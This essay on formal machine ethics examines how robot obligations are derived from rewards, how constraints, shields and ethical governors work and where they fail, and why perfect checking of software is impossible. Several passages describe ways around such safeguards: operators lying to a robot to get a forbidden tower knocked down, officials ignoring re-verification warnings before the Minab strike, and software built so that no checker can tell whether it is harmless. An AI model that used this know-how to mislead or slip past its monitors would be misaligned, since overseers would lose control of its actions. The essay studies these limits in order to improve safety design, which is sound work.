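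This definition covers only the robot's next action. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) added obligations for a robot that acts optimally from then on. Such a robot is obligated to ensure A if every optimal policy, followed indefinitely, guarantees A.

In the main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind and should keep away from a playground. A smaller version is easy to work out by hand.

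| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | Offices | Playground | Car park |
| **Middle** | Start | Street | Hospital |
| **South** | Canal | Canal | Canal |

The drone moves one square at a time, but not diagonally. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the hospital adds 10 and ends the flight. The only wind is over the street, where any move has a 30% chance of taking the drone into the playground instead. For simplicity, γ is 1.

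From the street, the drone flies east. It has a 70% chance of reaching the hospital in one move, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Otherwise it lands in the playground and needs two more moves, through the car park, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The expected value from the street is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4, and subtracting 1 for the move from the start to the street leaves 7.4. The canal route takes four moves and is worth 6. The route through the street is therefore optimal, and it avoids the playground with a probability of 0.7. The drone thus has an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.6, but not with a probability of at least 0.75.

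### Checking a policy

The program by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas does this calculation in three steps:

1. It finds the optimal policy by applying the equation for Q repeatedly until the numbers settle.
2. It deletes every action that the policy does not take. What remains is a Markov chain, which contains chance but no choices.
3. It passes the chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilities, which determines whether A holds.

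When several policies are equally good, the program keeps only one, although the definition requires all of them to guarantee A. If both routes to the hospital were worth 6, the answer could depend on which one the program kept.

The first step calculates the best policy rather than using the one the robot has learned, so the result is the set of obligations the robot has, given its rewards. To check whether a trained robot fulfils them, engineers have to apply the second and third steps to its learned policy.

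The method handles contrary-to-duty obligations well, because the program can find the best policy from any state, including one the robot should not be in. In one test, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint on its next move with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked the second obligation by forcing the drone north and running the program from there.

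They also tested the program on a larger model, of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Each of the obligations they reported took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary laptop processor, which is reasonable for work at the design stage. But the obligations concerned only the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, and the model was an approximation based on data from a cart that had moved at random. A home robot with a camera would need a model that also includes people.

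### Changing a policy that breaks a rule

Suppose the drone must avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. Engineers could adjust the rewards until the best policy complies, or leave the rewards alone and choose only among policies that comply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas preferred the second option because it keeps the drone's mission separate from its duties and lets engineers see how much each duty reduces the drone's reward.

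In their own grid, the policy with the highest reward had an expected value of 142 but almost always took the drone over the playground. Their most successful method adjusted the policy towards safety whenever the probability of avoiding the playground was below 0.75, and towards reward whenever it was above. The expected value settled at almost 120, about 15% below that of the highest-reward policy. However, the probability kept moving above and below 0.75, so engineers would need to stop adjusting the policy when it was high enough.

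They also tried an exception that let the drone fly over the playground if it visited a checkpoint where people inspected the cargo. The best policy that used this exception was worth less than 40. The policy depended only on the drone's current square, so the drone could not take the shorter route after its inspection. Many ordinary rules depend on what has happened before, such as whether a patient has already refused help. A designer can include the past in each state's description, but this multiplies the number of states.

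In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) improve a policy one state at a time. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. In each state, it discards actions that would make the probability of satisfying the constraint too low, then switches to the best remaining action if that increases the expected reward. It stops when a complete pass through the states leaves the policy unchanged.

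In the small grid, the algorithm could start with the canal route. If the required probability is 0.75, it discards the move into the street, because from there the drone avoids the playground with a probability of only 0.7. The drone then keeps to the canal route, which has a value of 6. If the required probability is 0.6, the algorithm accepts the street, and the value rises to 7.4.

Makarova and Abbas proved that the algorithm ends at a local optimum, where no change to a single state would increase the reward without violating the constraint. This can be far from the best policy. In one test with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although one worth 78.71 also satisfied the constraint. Making some choices at random helps it escape local optima. In a test where a robot had to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of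 100 runs with the best setting. Each test took between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, but the models had only four or six states.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the constraint survives every change, but the algorithm as printed checks the probability from the state where the action changes, not from the start. Suppose a drone must have at least a 75% chance of a safe flight. Its current policy has an 80% chance of getting through the first part safely, and the second part is completely safe, so the policy satisfies the constraint. The algorithm may then replace the second part with a shortcut that is safe 75% of the time, because it checks only the probability from that point on. The chance of a safe flight from the start falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, which is below the required 75%. Recalculating the probability from the start after every change would prevent this.

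### Are these moral obligations?

In the small grid, the optimal policy takes the drone into the playground with a probability of 0.3. The drone therefore ought to see to it that it enters the playground with a probability of at least 0.25, by the same definition that gave it an obligation to be fairly careful. This obligation reflects a property of the policy that earns the most reward, rather than a moral duty.

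Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote in 2022 that their logic makes no commitment to an ethical theory, and that a choice of utilities contains values that ought to be made explicit. In their example, a designer checks that a nurse robot has an obligation to help patients and is surprised to find that it also has an obligation to speed away afterwards. Here "obligation" is useful as a diagnosis of what the rewards actually favour.

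The surprising obligations are hard to find, because a list of even fairly short obligations can exceed 100,000 formulas, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a tool that learns from a person's ratings which formulas are interesting. In a pilot study with four graduate students, the tool's suggestions scored an average of 66 out of 100, compared with 13 for random suggestions. The students worked with a grid that had no moral content, so it is unclear whether the tool would find the nurse robot's bad habit.

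If the rewards are wrong, the obligations are wrong too. Suppose the designer of the small grid subtracts a penalty for entering the playground. With a penalty of 4, the street is worth 7.4 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 and remains optimal. With a penalty of 5, it is worth 5.9, and the drone ought to take the canal and avoid the playground completely. The drone's duty to the children therefore depends on the penalty the designer chooses, and the program would give either answer with equal certainty.

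A constraint that people write themselves avoids this problem because it holds whatever the rewards are. In stit logic, however, obligations come from utilities, so Makarova and Abbas treated the constraint as if it came from a second, unwritten reward. They pointed out that such a reward may not exist, because no step-by-step reward can capture certain requirements in a related logic. A formula would then have to define which histories are best, so the utilities would come from the obligation. They found this circularity troubling for stit logic, but it mostly helps engineers, who can state the duty directly. Their proof uses only the formula about probabilities, not the operators for agency and obligation.

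A written constraint does not protect against an inaccurate model or against harms that nobody listed. If the chance of wind over the street is really 50% instead of the model's 30%, a drone that the algorithm approved as having at least a 0.6 probability of avoiding the playground will avoid it only half the time.

### Legal rules for a robot arm

The alternative is to leave the learned policy as it is and block forbidden actions. Researchers call a component that does this during learning a shield. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested one in 24 random grids, where the agent had to stay away from coins that would have increased its reward. With the shield, the agent never took a forbidden action. But when it learned only from its rewards, it did not learn to avoid the coins. Without the shield, its chance of complying was then below 0.2 on average, so engineers who rely on a shield alone have to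 leave it in place.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, put a set of legal rules between a robot's predictions and its actions. In their simulation, an arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid whose centre cell is off limits. The arm has a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict the result of each push. A planner uses it to explore sequences of up to three pushes. Other small networks read the cube's position from the predictions, and a legal reasoner decides which pushes are forbidden.

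The rules use defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another and an obligation can come with a substitute that applies after a violation. The arm is forbidden to enter the centre cell, but a green sign overrides the ban. To get a green sign, the arm must first take the cube to a check-in cell without crossing the centre. If it has already crossed the centre, the sign turns red, which obliges the arm to enter the centre. This obligation conflicts with the ban, and a further rule then requires the arm to stop moving.

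Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the planner 400 times. Without the laws, the arm got the cube to its goal in 99.8% of runs. With them, it did so in 66.2% and obeyed the law in 64.7%, 5.9 times as often as without them. A third version penalised each violation by the equivalent of half a cell of progress. It got the cube to its goal in 95.8% of runs but obeyed the rule about the centre in only 44.8%.

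Most of the remaining violations came from errors in prediction and perception. When the researchers gave the planner perfect information about the cube, it complied with the law in 93% of runs. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the ordinary version's compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. The errors also created duties that should not have existed. The reasoner generated a duty for the arm to move the cube out of the centre 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre.

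The score also depends on what "in the centre cell" means. If the cube counts as in the cell whenever any part of it is inside, the law-abiding version obeyed that rule in 65.5% of runs. If the cube counts only when its middle is inside and it is at rest, the version obeyed the rule in 97.8% of the same runs. A legislator who wrote the rule would probably not have thought of this choice, and an engineer would have to make it.

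The robot was slow because planning each push took 12.5 seconds; legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision. Waldner and colleagues could also add a law during a run. In 152 runs, the cube was in the centre when they did so, mostly under a permission that the new law cancelled. A fair legal system would not count the cube's earlier, permitted presence as a violation, but would still require the arm to move it out. The arm had done so by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

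Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that, like the third version of the arm, penalises violations. It can be added to any learned policy, and it chooses the action that minimises the sum of the squared distance from the policy's proposed action and a weighted penalty for breaking norms. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 2 metres per second where the limit is 1, and the penalty equals the excess speed. With a weight of 1, the sum is lowest at 1.5 metres per second, so the filtered robot still speeds. The weight must be at least 2 to bring it down to the limit. Allowing some violations may suit norms of politeness, but it is a poor way to protect people from a fast machine.

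### A governor that reads task descriptions

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a learned component to make the ethical judgement itself. A small language model, trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, reads a description of the robot arm's task and estimates the probability p that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates

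risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance.

If the risk reaches a preset threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task. Like Arkin's governor for armed drones, this governor can block an action, but the threshold is its only symbolic part, and it has no rules that someone could look up afterwards. The last two terms in the risk formula hardly matter, because the variance is high when the uncertainty is low. Together they add between 0.05 and 0.1 to the risk, whatever p is.

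The language model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 acceptable ones. Its errors on new examples grew more severe as training continued, a sign that it was memorising its training data. A cautious safety filter should raise false alarms more often than it misses dangers, so these results do not fit the researchers' description of them as consistent with such a filter. The researchers tested the governor on simulated tasks and intended it to supplement ordinary safety sensors. It needs those sensors because a sentence such as "put the knife in the drawer" does not indicate whether someone's hand is in the drawer.

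### Written constitutions

When a general language model runs a robot, its developers can give it a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language. In constitutional training, as *Formal Raising* describes it, the principles are used mainly to produce critiques, revised answers and preferences from which the model learns. This can make violations rare but does not rule them out, whereas a formal check can rule them out within a model of the system. The advantage of a constitution is that nobody has to translate words like "manipulative" into conditions beforehand. A formal checker can reject a plan to put misleading emotional pressure on someone only if another component has already labelled the plan as manipulative. Developers therefore have to test compliance with a constitution in trials like those of the robot arm, counting cases where the robot misjudged the situation separately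 from those where it understood the situation and broke the principle anyway. They would have to repeat the trials whenever they replaced the language model, even if the constitution stayed the same.

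## What a robot must know before it can follow a simple rule

A robot can break even a simple rule if it misjudges its situation. Gordon Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a robot in a room full of soda-can towers. The robot's only moral rule is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The operator owns every tower except the red one, which belongs to someone who is absent.

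Briggs deliberately chose a trivial rule. Writing a program that applies it perfectly is easy, so if the robot still does wrong, the problem must be in the information the program receives.

### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

The first robot, M1, refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it until it faces the red tower and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower because it lacks the information that this will destroy the tower. Similarly, a hospital robot that must not end life support might unplug a ventilator to charge its own battery if it lacks the information that unplugging a ventilator ends life support.

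Programmers can add the missing fact, but they also have to account for cases where the red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples onto it. They have to add many more facts if the robot can throw things or repaint towers. A malicious operator needs to find only one harmful result that the robot cannot infer.

The robot also has to infer what its actions leave unchanged. Suppose its programmers specify that painting a tower gives it a new colour and that moving a tower gives it a new position. The robot paints a tower green and moves it to a corner. In ordinary logic, the robot cannot infer that the tower is still green, because the specification does not rule out that moving a tower changes its colour. The programmers could add a formula for each property that an action does not affect, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 formulas.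 The frame problem is the problem of describing the effects of actions in logic without writing all these formulas.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this technical problem. Their solutions typically assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed. The event calculus used to test for double effect works this way.

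The assumption can still mislead a robot that does not learn of a change. In *FRAME PROBLEM*, Lormand (1998) gives the example of selling a lamp, which changes who owns it. A sale leaves no visible trace, so if the absent owner sells the red tower to the operator by phone, the robot will keep protecting it. Repainting can cause the opposite mistake. If the robot looks up owners by colour and the operator has painted the red tower green, the robot will conclude that the operator owns it.

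Philosophers also use "frame problem" for the wider question of how a robot could work out which of its beliefs an action affects without checking them all. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. The cup has moved and the teapot has not, but any spoon in the cup has moved too. Many programs would miss the spoon because they update only the facts that an action directly concerns. To avoid this, the robot has to know that spoons are relevant, and what is relevant depends on the task. Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is, partly because people overlook consequences too.

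Briggs was concerned with the wider problem, because a robot that considered every consequence might never act. With ten possible actions there are a million sequences of six, and any of them might end with the red tower on the floor. An armed robot might still be computing how its operators could misuse it when the enemy attacked. Arkin had proposed a "responsibility adviser", which lets an operator override the ethical governor after entering credentials that the system stores for later review. Briggs thought this would also deal with the robot's failure to act. But in the room with the towers, the operator is the person trying to misuse the robot, so an override would give the decision to the wrong person, and the stored credentials would only help to assign blame afterwards.

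### What the operator believes and wants

Briggs also suggested that a robot could track how much it trusts its operator and check orders from an untrustworthy operator more thoroughly. To do that well, the robot needs a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

Three more imaginary robots show why this is difficult. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", believes everything the operator tells it. When the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, GI-1 knocks the tower down. GI-2 can test its sensors and trusts them more than it trusts the operator. But when the operator claims that the owner has given the operator the red tower, no sensor in the room can disprove it, and GI-2 knocks the tower down. GI/PS-1, a "gullible idiot/paranoid skeptic", stops believing the operator after any unethical order. This prevents a liar from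 fooling it, but an honest user who forgot which tower was which can no longer explain the mistake, so the robot becomes useless to them.

The robot therefore has to tell malice from forgetfulness. According to Briggs, it would need to establish that the operator knows the rule, knows that this order will destroy the tower, and still wants the robot to obey. When the operator tells it to go straight, the robot could object that this would knock down the red tower, and a forgetful operator would apologise. But a liar would make something up, and Briggs acknowledged that it is hard to judge people's honesty from what they say. Doctors face the same difficulty with patients who may be faking pain to get drugs.

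Even a perfect lie detector would not be enough, because the rule depends on who owns the tower and an honest operator can be wrong about that. The operator might have misunderstood the owner and believe that the tower was a gift.

Care robots also need to know what people believe. Dennis and Fisher gave the example of a robot in a smoker's home. People may smoke in their own homes, so the robot might check that the smoker knows the risks and, if so, leave them alone. Judging what the smoker knows is harder than detecting a cigarette. *MindPower* (2025) tests robot agents on inferring what each person can see, know or believe, including whether someone is wrong about where an object is. Its scoring instructions ask for a "helper perspective". A helper can usually assume that people want to correct their false beliefs, whereas Briggs's operator is trying to give the robot a false belief.

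### Correct rules and wrong labels

Grounding means deciding from sensor data whether a term in a rule applies, such as "red", "distressed" or "non-combatant". A proof about the rule does not cover this step. Suppose engineers prove the following property of an armed drone:

□∀x (labelled_noncombatant(x) → ¬attacks(x))

The property requires that the drone never attack anyone it has labelled a non-combatant. A drone that labels everyone in a village a combatant can attack them all without violating the property, so Arkin's group had to assume that the labels were accurate.

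Even an accurate detector can mislabel many people. Suppose that 100 of a town's 10,000 people are combatants, and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians.

| | Flagged as combatants | Labelled non-combatants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Civilians | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

If the drone attacked all 198 people flagged, it would kill 99 civilians without breaking the rule as written, because none of them had the label "non-combatant".

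This happens because there are 99 times as many civilians as combatants, so 1% of the civilians is as many people as 99% of the combatants. Let b be the proportion of people who are combatants, s the proportion of combatants that the detector flags, and f the proportion of civilians that it flags. Then

proportion of flagged people who are combatants = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

If half the people were combatants, 99% of those flagged would be combatants. To reach 99% in the town, the detector could flag only one of the 9,900 civilians, an error rate of about 0.01% instead of 1%.

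A care robot that looks for distress has the same problem. Most residents of a nursing home are not highly distressed most of the time, so the detector has far more opportunities to mistake a calm person for a distressed one than to recognise real distress. Even if it rarely makes that mistake, many of its alarms will be false. The robot would then be following the curtain rule when it opened the curtains for calm residents who are undressed.

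The measurements may also be unsuitable. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi classify a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium and only a rate above 180 as fully high. These numbers match a common rule of thumb for exercise, which sets the maximum heart rate at 220 minus the person's age and the target range at 50 to 85% of that maximum. A frightened, seated person with a heart rate of 120 would therefore count as medium, while someone who has just got off an exercise bike at 170 would count as partly high. There seem to be no published figures for how often a care robot using such a rule would be wrong.

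Public evidence from war is mostly individual cases. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces probably responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, about ten years after it had been fenced off and turned into a school. In effect, the database treated the building as unchanged until someone entered a change, which is the assumption that solves the technical frame problem. A rule against attacking schools would not have helped, because the building was not labelled a school.

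AI's role in the strike is still unresolved. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

An earlier case involved a different kind of mistake. During a US raid in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two farm labourers and maimed a third, though the US military rejected the survivor's claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people inside were wrongly treated as enemies. The number of US strikes that used Maven in Iraq and Syria is classified, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

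### Terms that people dispute even when they know the facts

Current satellite images would have corrected the label on the school, but better information cannot settle what a disputed term means. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Suppose a man builds roadside bombs in a workshop and sells them to fighters, who plant them. Even when lawyers agree on what he does, some consider it direct participation, while others compare it to working in a munitions factory, which does not count.

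A patient's "best interests" can be just as contentious. An operation might give a woman with severe dementia another year of life, much of it in pain and confusion. Her doctors and family may agree on this forecast but disagree about whether the operation is in her best interests, because they value that year differently.

The Minab strike led to a similar disagreement about intention, which the test for double effect represents with a single operator. Intentionally attacking civilian objects is a war crime. According to Just Security, an error caused by outdated data falls well short of this. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to verify the target was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible intended to attack civilians or consciously accepted the risk. The two analyses differ on what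 one can infer from such a failure and on how much "intentionally" requires.

When the meaning of a term is disputed, a detector's accuracy measures only how often it agrees with the people who labelled the examples. If an army's lawyers label every bomb-maker a direct participant, a detector that flags every bomb-maker scores 100%, but other lawyers will still object. It would be better to write the lawyers' decision as an explicit rule, so that the detector only has to recognise bomb-making and critics can see what the army has decided. Someone still has to make that decision before the unusual cases arise.

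### What the remedies cost

Designers can require more confidence before the robot acts. In the town, a stricter threshold might flag 80 combatants and 8 civilians. Only one in eleven people flagged would be a civilian, but the robot would miss 20 combatants instead of one. For a care robot, a stricter threshold for distress leaves more distressed people behind closed curtains.

The confidence figure can also be misleading. If engineers calibrate the detector on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, a person in the town whom it rates as 99% likely to be a combatant has only a 50% chance of being one. The laws of war set their own threshold by requiring an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is civilian. At Minab, however, nothing in the outdated entry indicated doubt.

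Another option is to leave the decision to a person. This makes sense for disputed terms because someone can then take responsibility for the answer, but it helps less with wrong labels unless that person has better information than the machine. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters, so Ramos authorised an attack, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos still argues that people should make lethal decisions in ground combat, because it takes judgement to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, injured or planting a bomb. But the incident is at least as good a reason to give people independent information, and Ramos accepts that AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

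People also need time to check. Witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In a nursing home, a robot that calls a nurse about every fast pulse takes her away from other residents, and she may start to ignore its calls.

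Designers can instead restrict the robot to places where labelling is easy. Ramos suggests that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors. Having fewer civilians in the area also reduces the number flagged by mistake. With 100 civilians instead of 9,900, the same detector would flag 99 combatants and one civilian. But the robot then cannot work in many of the places where people want it, such as a city or a bedroom. Someone also has to notice when conditions change, such as when fishing boats enter the area.

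Engineers can also state the assumptions behind a proof and have the robot monitor them while it works. One assumption might be that someone has checked every target against images less than 30 days old. Software can easily compare dates, so a governor could block any attack that fails this test. A rule like this, about how the robot got its information, is much easier to enforce than a rule about who is a combatant.

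The US military already had a weaker version of this safeguard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting software repeatedly warned officials to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". A governor that blocked the attack would have been harder to ignore, but it would delay attacks on real military targets whenever the images were too old. Commanders would want a way to override it, or might treat the check as a formality.

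US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second check is useful only if it draws on different evidence, because two programs that rely on the same outdated database will give matching results. A robot also cannot monitor some assumptions with its sensors. Briggs's robot could check its camera every second and still not find out whether the red tower's owner had given the tower away.

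## A moral choice that no program can always get right

A robot can be unable to work out what to do even when it has every relevant fact and rules whose meaning nobody disputes. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed such a case in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They were arguing against the promise that engineers could make weapons morally superior to soldiers by programming the laws of war into them. They started with the trolley problem and removed, one at a time, the ordinary reasons a choice is hard.

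### Four trolleys

In the first variant, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of children. You can switch it to another track, where it would severely injure some workmen. Neither choice is simply right, although one may be the lesser evil.

The other three variants each have a right choice. In the second, the switch already points to an abandoned track, where the trolley will slow down safely. From a distance you see a notorious villainess who seems about to flip the switch towards the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. But she is just then renouncing evil and will leave the switch alone, so the shot would injure her needlessly. If she has free will, her decision may not be settled until she makes it, and no amount of information would help you.

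Englert and colleagues did not want their argument to depend on free will, so in the third variant she is already pulling the lever. But the switch has rusted and will not move. The outcome is now fixed, and you lack only one fact.

Englert and colleagues acknowledged that people fail in these cases as easily as robots do. Calling these choices failures is also harsh, because the researchers judged each one by what would actually have happened. Under the legal standard of what a reasonable attacker would have concluded at the time, it could well be right to shoot someone who is visibly trying to kill the workmen.

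In the fourth variant, the railway repairs the switch and installs an automatic controller. The same villainess, who now seems to have reformed, wrote its software. She delivers the controller in person and hands over the source code. The software might still direct a train onto a track where people are working, perhaps on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals.

A robot guard must decide whether to detain a woman who has brought software to install. If the software can never misdirect a train, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. If it can, the robot must keep her in custody. The robot has all the code, which determines the answer, and it has no deadline. Englert and colleagues proved that no program can make this decision correctly for every piece of software she might bring.

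### The halting problem

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Some programs run forever, for instance because they repeat the same step endlessly. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

Suppose someone had written such a program, called Forecast. It would then be easy to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

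1. It runs Forecast to find out whether P finishes when P's own text is its input.
2. If the answer is "finishes", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

We can run Contrary with its own text as input. If Contrary finishes on this input, Forecast outputs "finishes", so Contrary loops forever. If Contrary runs forever, Forecast outputs "runs forever", so Contrary finishes. Both cases are contradictory, so Forecast cannot exist.

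The villainess can exploit this by writing software that first runs some program B and then misdirects a train. The train is in danger only if B finishes, and no robot can determine for every B whether it will. But a railway could refuse a controller that might get stuck in a loop. Englert and colleagues therefore had her promise that the software runs in linear time. This means that it always finishes, within c × n + c steps for an input of n binary signals, where c is some fixed number.

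It still does. Take any program B and an input y for it. The engineer can write a controller A that works like this:

1. Receive a sequence of signals and let n be its length.
2. Simulate the first n steps of B on y.
3. If B has finished by then, direct the train onto the closed track. Otherwise, keep the train on the open one.

Counting the steps efficiently takes some care, but computer scientists know how to keep the total within linear time. If B finishes after 5,000 steps, A is harmless for every input of up to 4,999 signals and misdirects the train for every longer one. If B never finishes, A is harmless for all inputs. A robot that could always determine whether A ever misdirects a train could therefore determine, for any B and y, whether B finishes on y. That is impossible, so no such robot can exist.

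### One checker for all programs, or a proof for one

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all software, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, suppose B searches through the whole numbers for a solution to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2 and a, b and c positive, and stops when it finds one. Pierre de Fermat asserted around 1637 that there are no solutions, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. A guard in 1990 could have studied this controller for years without being able to release the engineer, but a guard today can release her because Wiles's proof shows that B never finishes. A robot could check a version of the proof too. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's model Claude wrote a complete version for the proof checker Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

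The engineer could then build in a different search. Programmers could add the right answer for each case the robot had failed on, but they would never finish, because every checker fails on infinitely many programs. If a checker failed on only finitely many, a finite list of corrections would make it perfect, and the theorem shows that no perfect checker can exist.

Englert and colleagues conceded that such cases might be rare and artificial. They noted that even defining what share of programs these cases make up is hard, because there are infinitely many programs and the answer depends on how one encodes them.

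The theorem also assumes that inputs can have any length, but real controllers have limits. Suppose the railway restarts the controller before it receives more than 500 million signals. The guard can then run B for 500 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer minutes at most. If B has not finished by then, no input the controller can receive will misdirect a train, and the engineer can go home.

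Other software is harder to check, even when it is finite. Every real computer has limited memory, so it has finitely many possible states, and a model checker could in principle search them all. But one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so in practice engineers run out of time and memory long before the halting problem becomes an obstacle. The model of the home robot Care-O-bot was small enough to search only because it left out nearly everything in the robot's memory except what its rules mentioned.

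### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

A checker can be safe without classifying every program correctly. A cautious one accepts software when it finds a proof that the software is harmless, and rejects everything else. If its method of proof is sound, it never accepts a dangerous controller. Bringsjord's group wanted the same caution about a robot's actions, so they required a proof that each one is permitted.

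It will always reject some harmless programs. Suppose a robot runs two searches side by side. One tries every possible input, shortest first, looking for one that makes the software misdirect a train. The other goes through every possible proof, looking for one that shows the software is harmless. If the software is dangerous, the first search eventually succeeds. If every harmless program had a proof, the second search would eventually succeed whenever the software was harmless, and the robot would be the perfect checker that cannot exist. So whatever system of proof the robot uses, some harmless programs have no proof in it.

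This is usually tolerable for a product, because the manufacturer can rewrite the software in a simpler form that is easier to prove safe. Rewriting does not solve the problem in the example, because the robot's decision also determines whether the engineer stays in custody. If her software is harmless but the robot finds no proof of this, she remains detained although she is innocent, and Englert and colleagues count that as a moral failure.

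The failure depends on there being only two choices. A sensible railway would let her go and decline to install the controller. It could also add a small device, similar to an ethical governor, that blocks any switch setting leading to a closed track. The device only has to recognise a dangerous command when it comes, not predict whether the software will ever give one. This works well for tracks because a list shows which are closed, but less well when recognising a harmful command requires a long prediction.

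Englert and colleagues also adapted the example to war. In their scenario, terrorists manipulate the software of self-driving cars so that whole convoys crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and check the autopilot's program. A drone must use deadly force to stop the convoy if, and only if, the program is malicious.

This version differs from the railway case in a way the paper does not discuss. A drone could hold its fire while it searches for an input that makes the autopilot cause a crash, and attack only if it finds one. It would then never attack a harmless convoy, and with unlimited time it would identify every malicious one. The guard at the railway cannot use the same method, because it has to act when the software is harmless, and an unsuccessful search never ends. The drone's difficulty is that the convoy may crash before the search succeeds, which is a serious problem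 but comes from the deadline rather than the halting problem.

### Advice for regulators

Englert and colleagues concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons and that it would be best never to develop them. The theorem alone cannot support these conclusions. It applies equally to the software in a railway switch or a washing machine, and nobody would ban those on the grounds that no checker is right about all possible software.

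Their other reasons are better. When an autonomous weapon crosses a border, it may be impossible to establish who sent it or whether it crossed by mistake, which makes such weapons attractive to governments that want to avoid blame. They also feared that a government could use their theorem to excuse a war crime as "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". This would be a poor excuse, because the theorem does not force anyone to deploy a weapon whose software lacks a proof. A government that deploys one has made a choice and can be held responsible for it.

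They added recommendations for intelligent machines in general, while stressing that these did not justify autonomous weapons:

- Each robot has a registered custodian who is legally responsible for it.
- An authority approves each type of machine before sale, as it does for cars.
- The producer submits a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check.
- The machine keeps a log with digital signatures, so that nobody can alter it later without detection.

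The third recommendation fits the theorem. Finding a proof may be impossible, but checking a finished one always ends, because the checker only has to go through it line by line. The software's producer has the harder job of finding the proof. If the engineer had written a proof along with her software, the robot could have released her the same day. The rule does not help with software that someone else has tampered with, since terrorists will not supply proofs.

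The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so the authority would have to judge the specification separately. Proportionality for an armed drone is harder to specify than a rule such as "No train enters a closed track." A signature on a log entry can show which machine made the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true.

### Whether people do better

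Passamonti (2024) drew the broader conclusion from the halting problem that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot reason morally as people do and are not moral agents. The main example is a military drone whose target is surrounded by human shields. The drone's reasoning might never end, and no "Moral Checking Machine" could determine in every such case whether the reasoning will end. Passamonti assumed that a human operator would always reach a decision.

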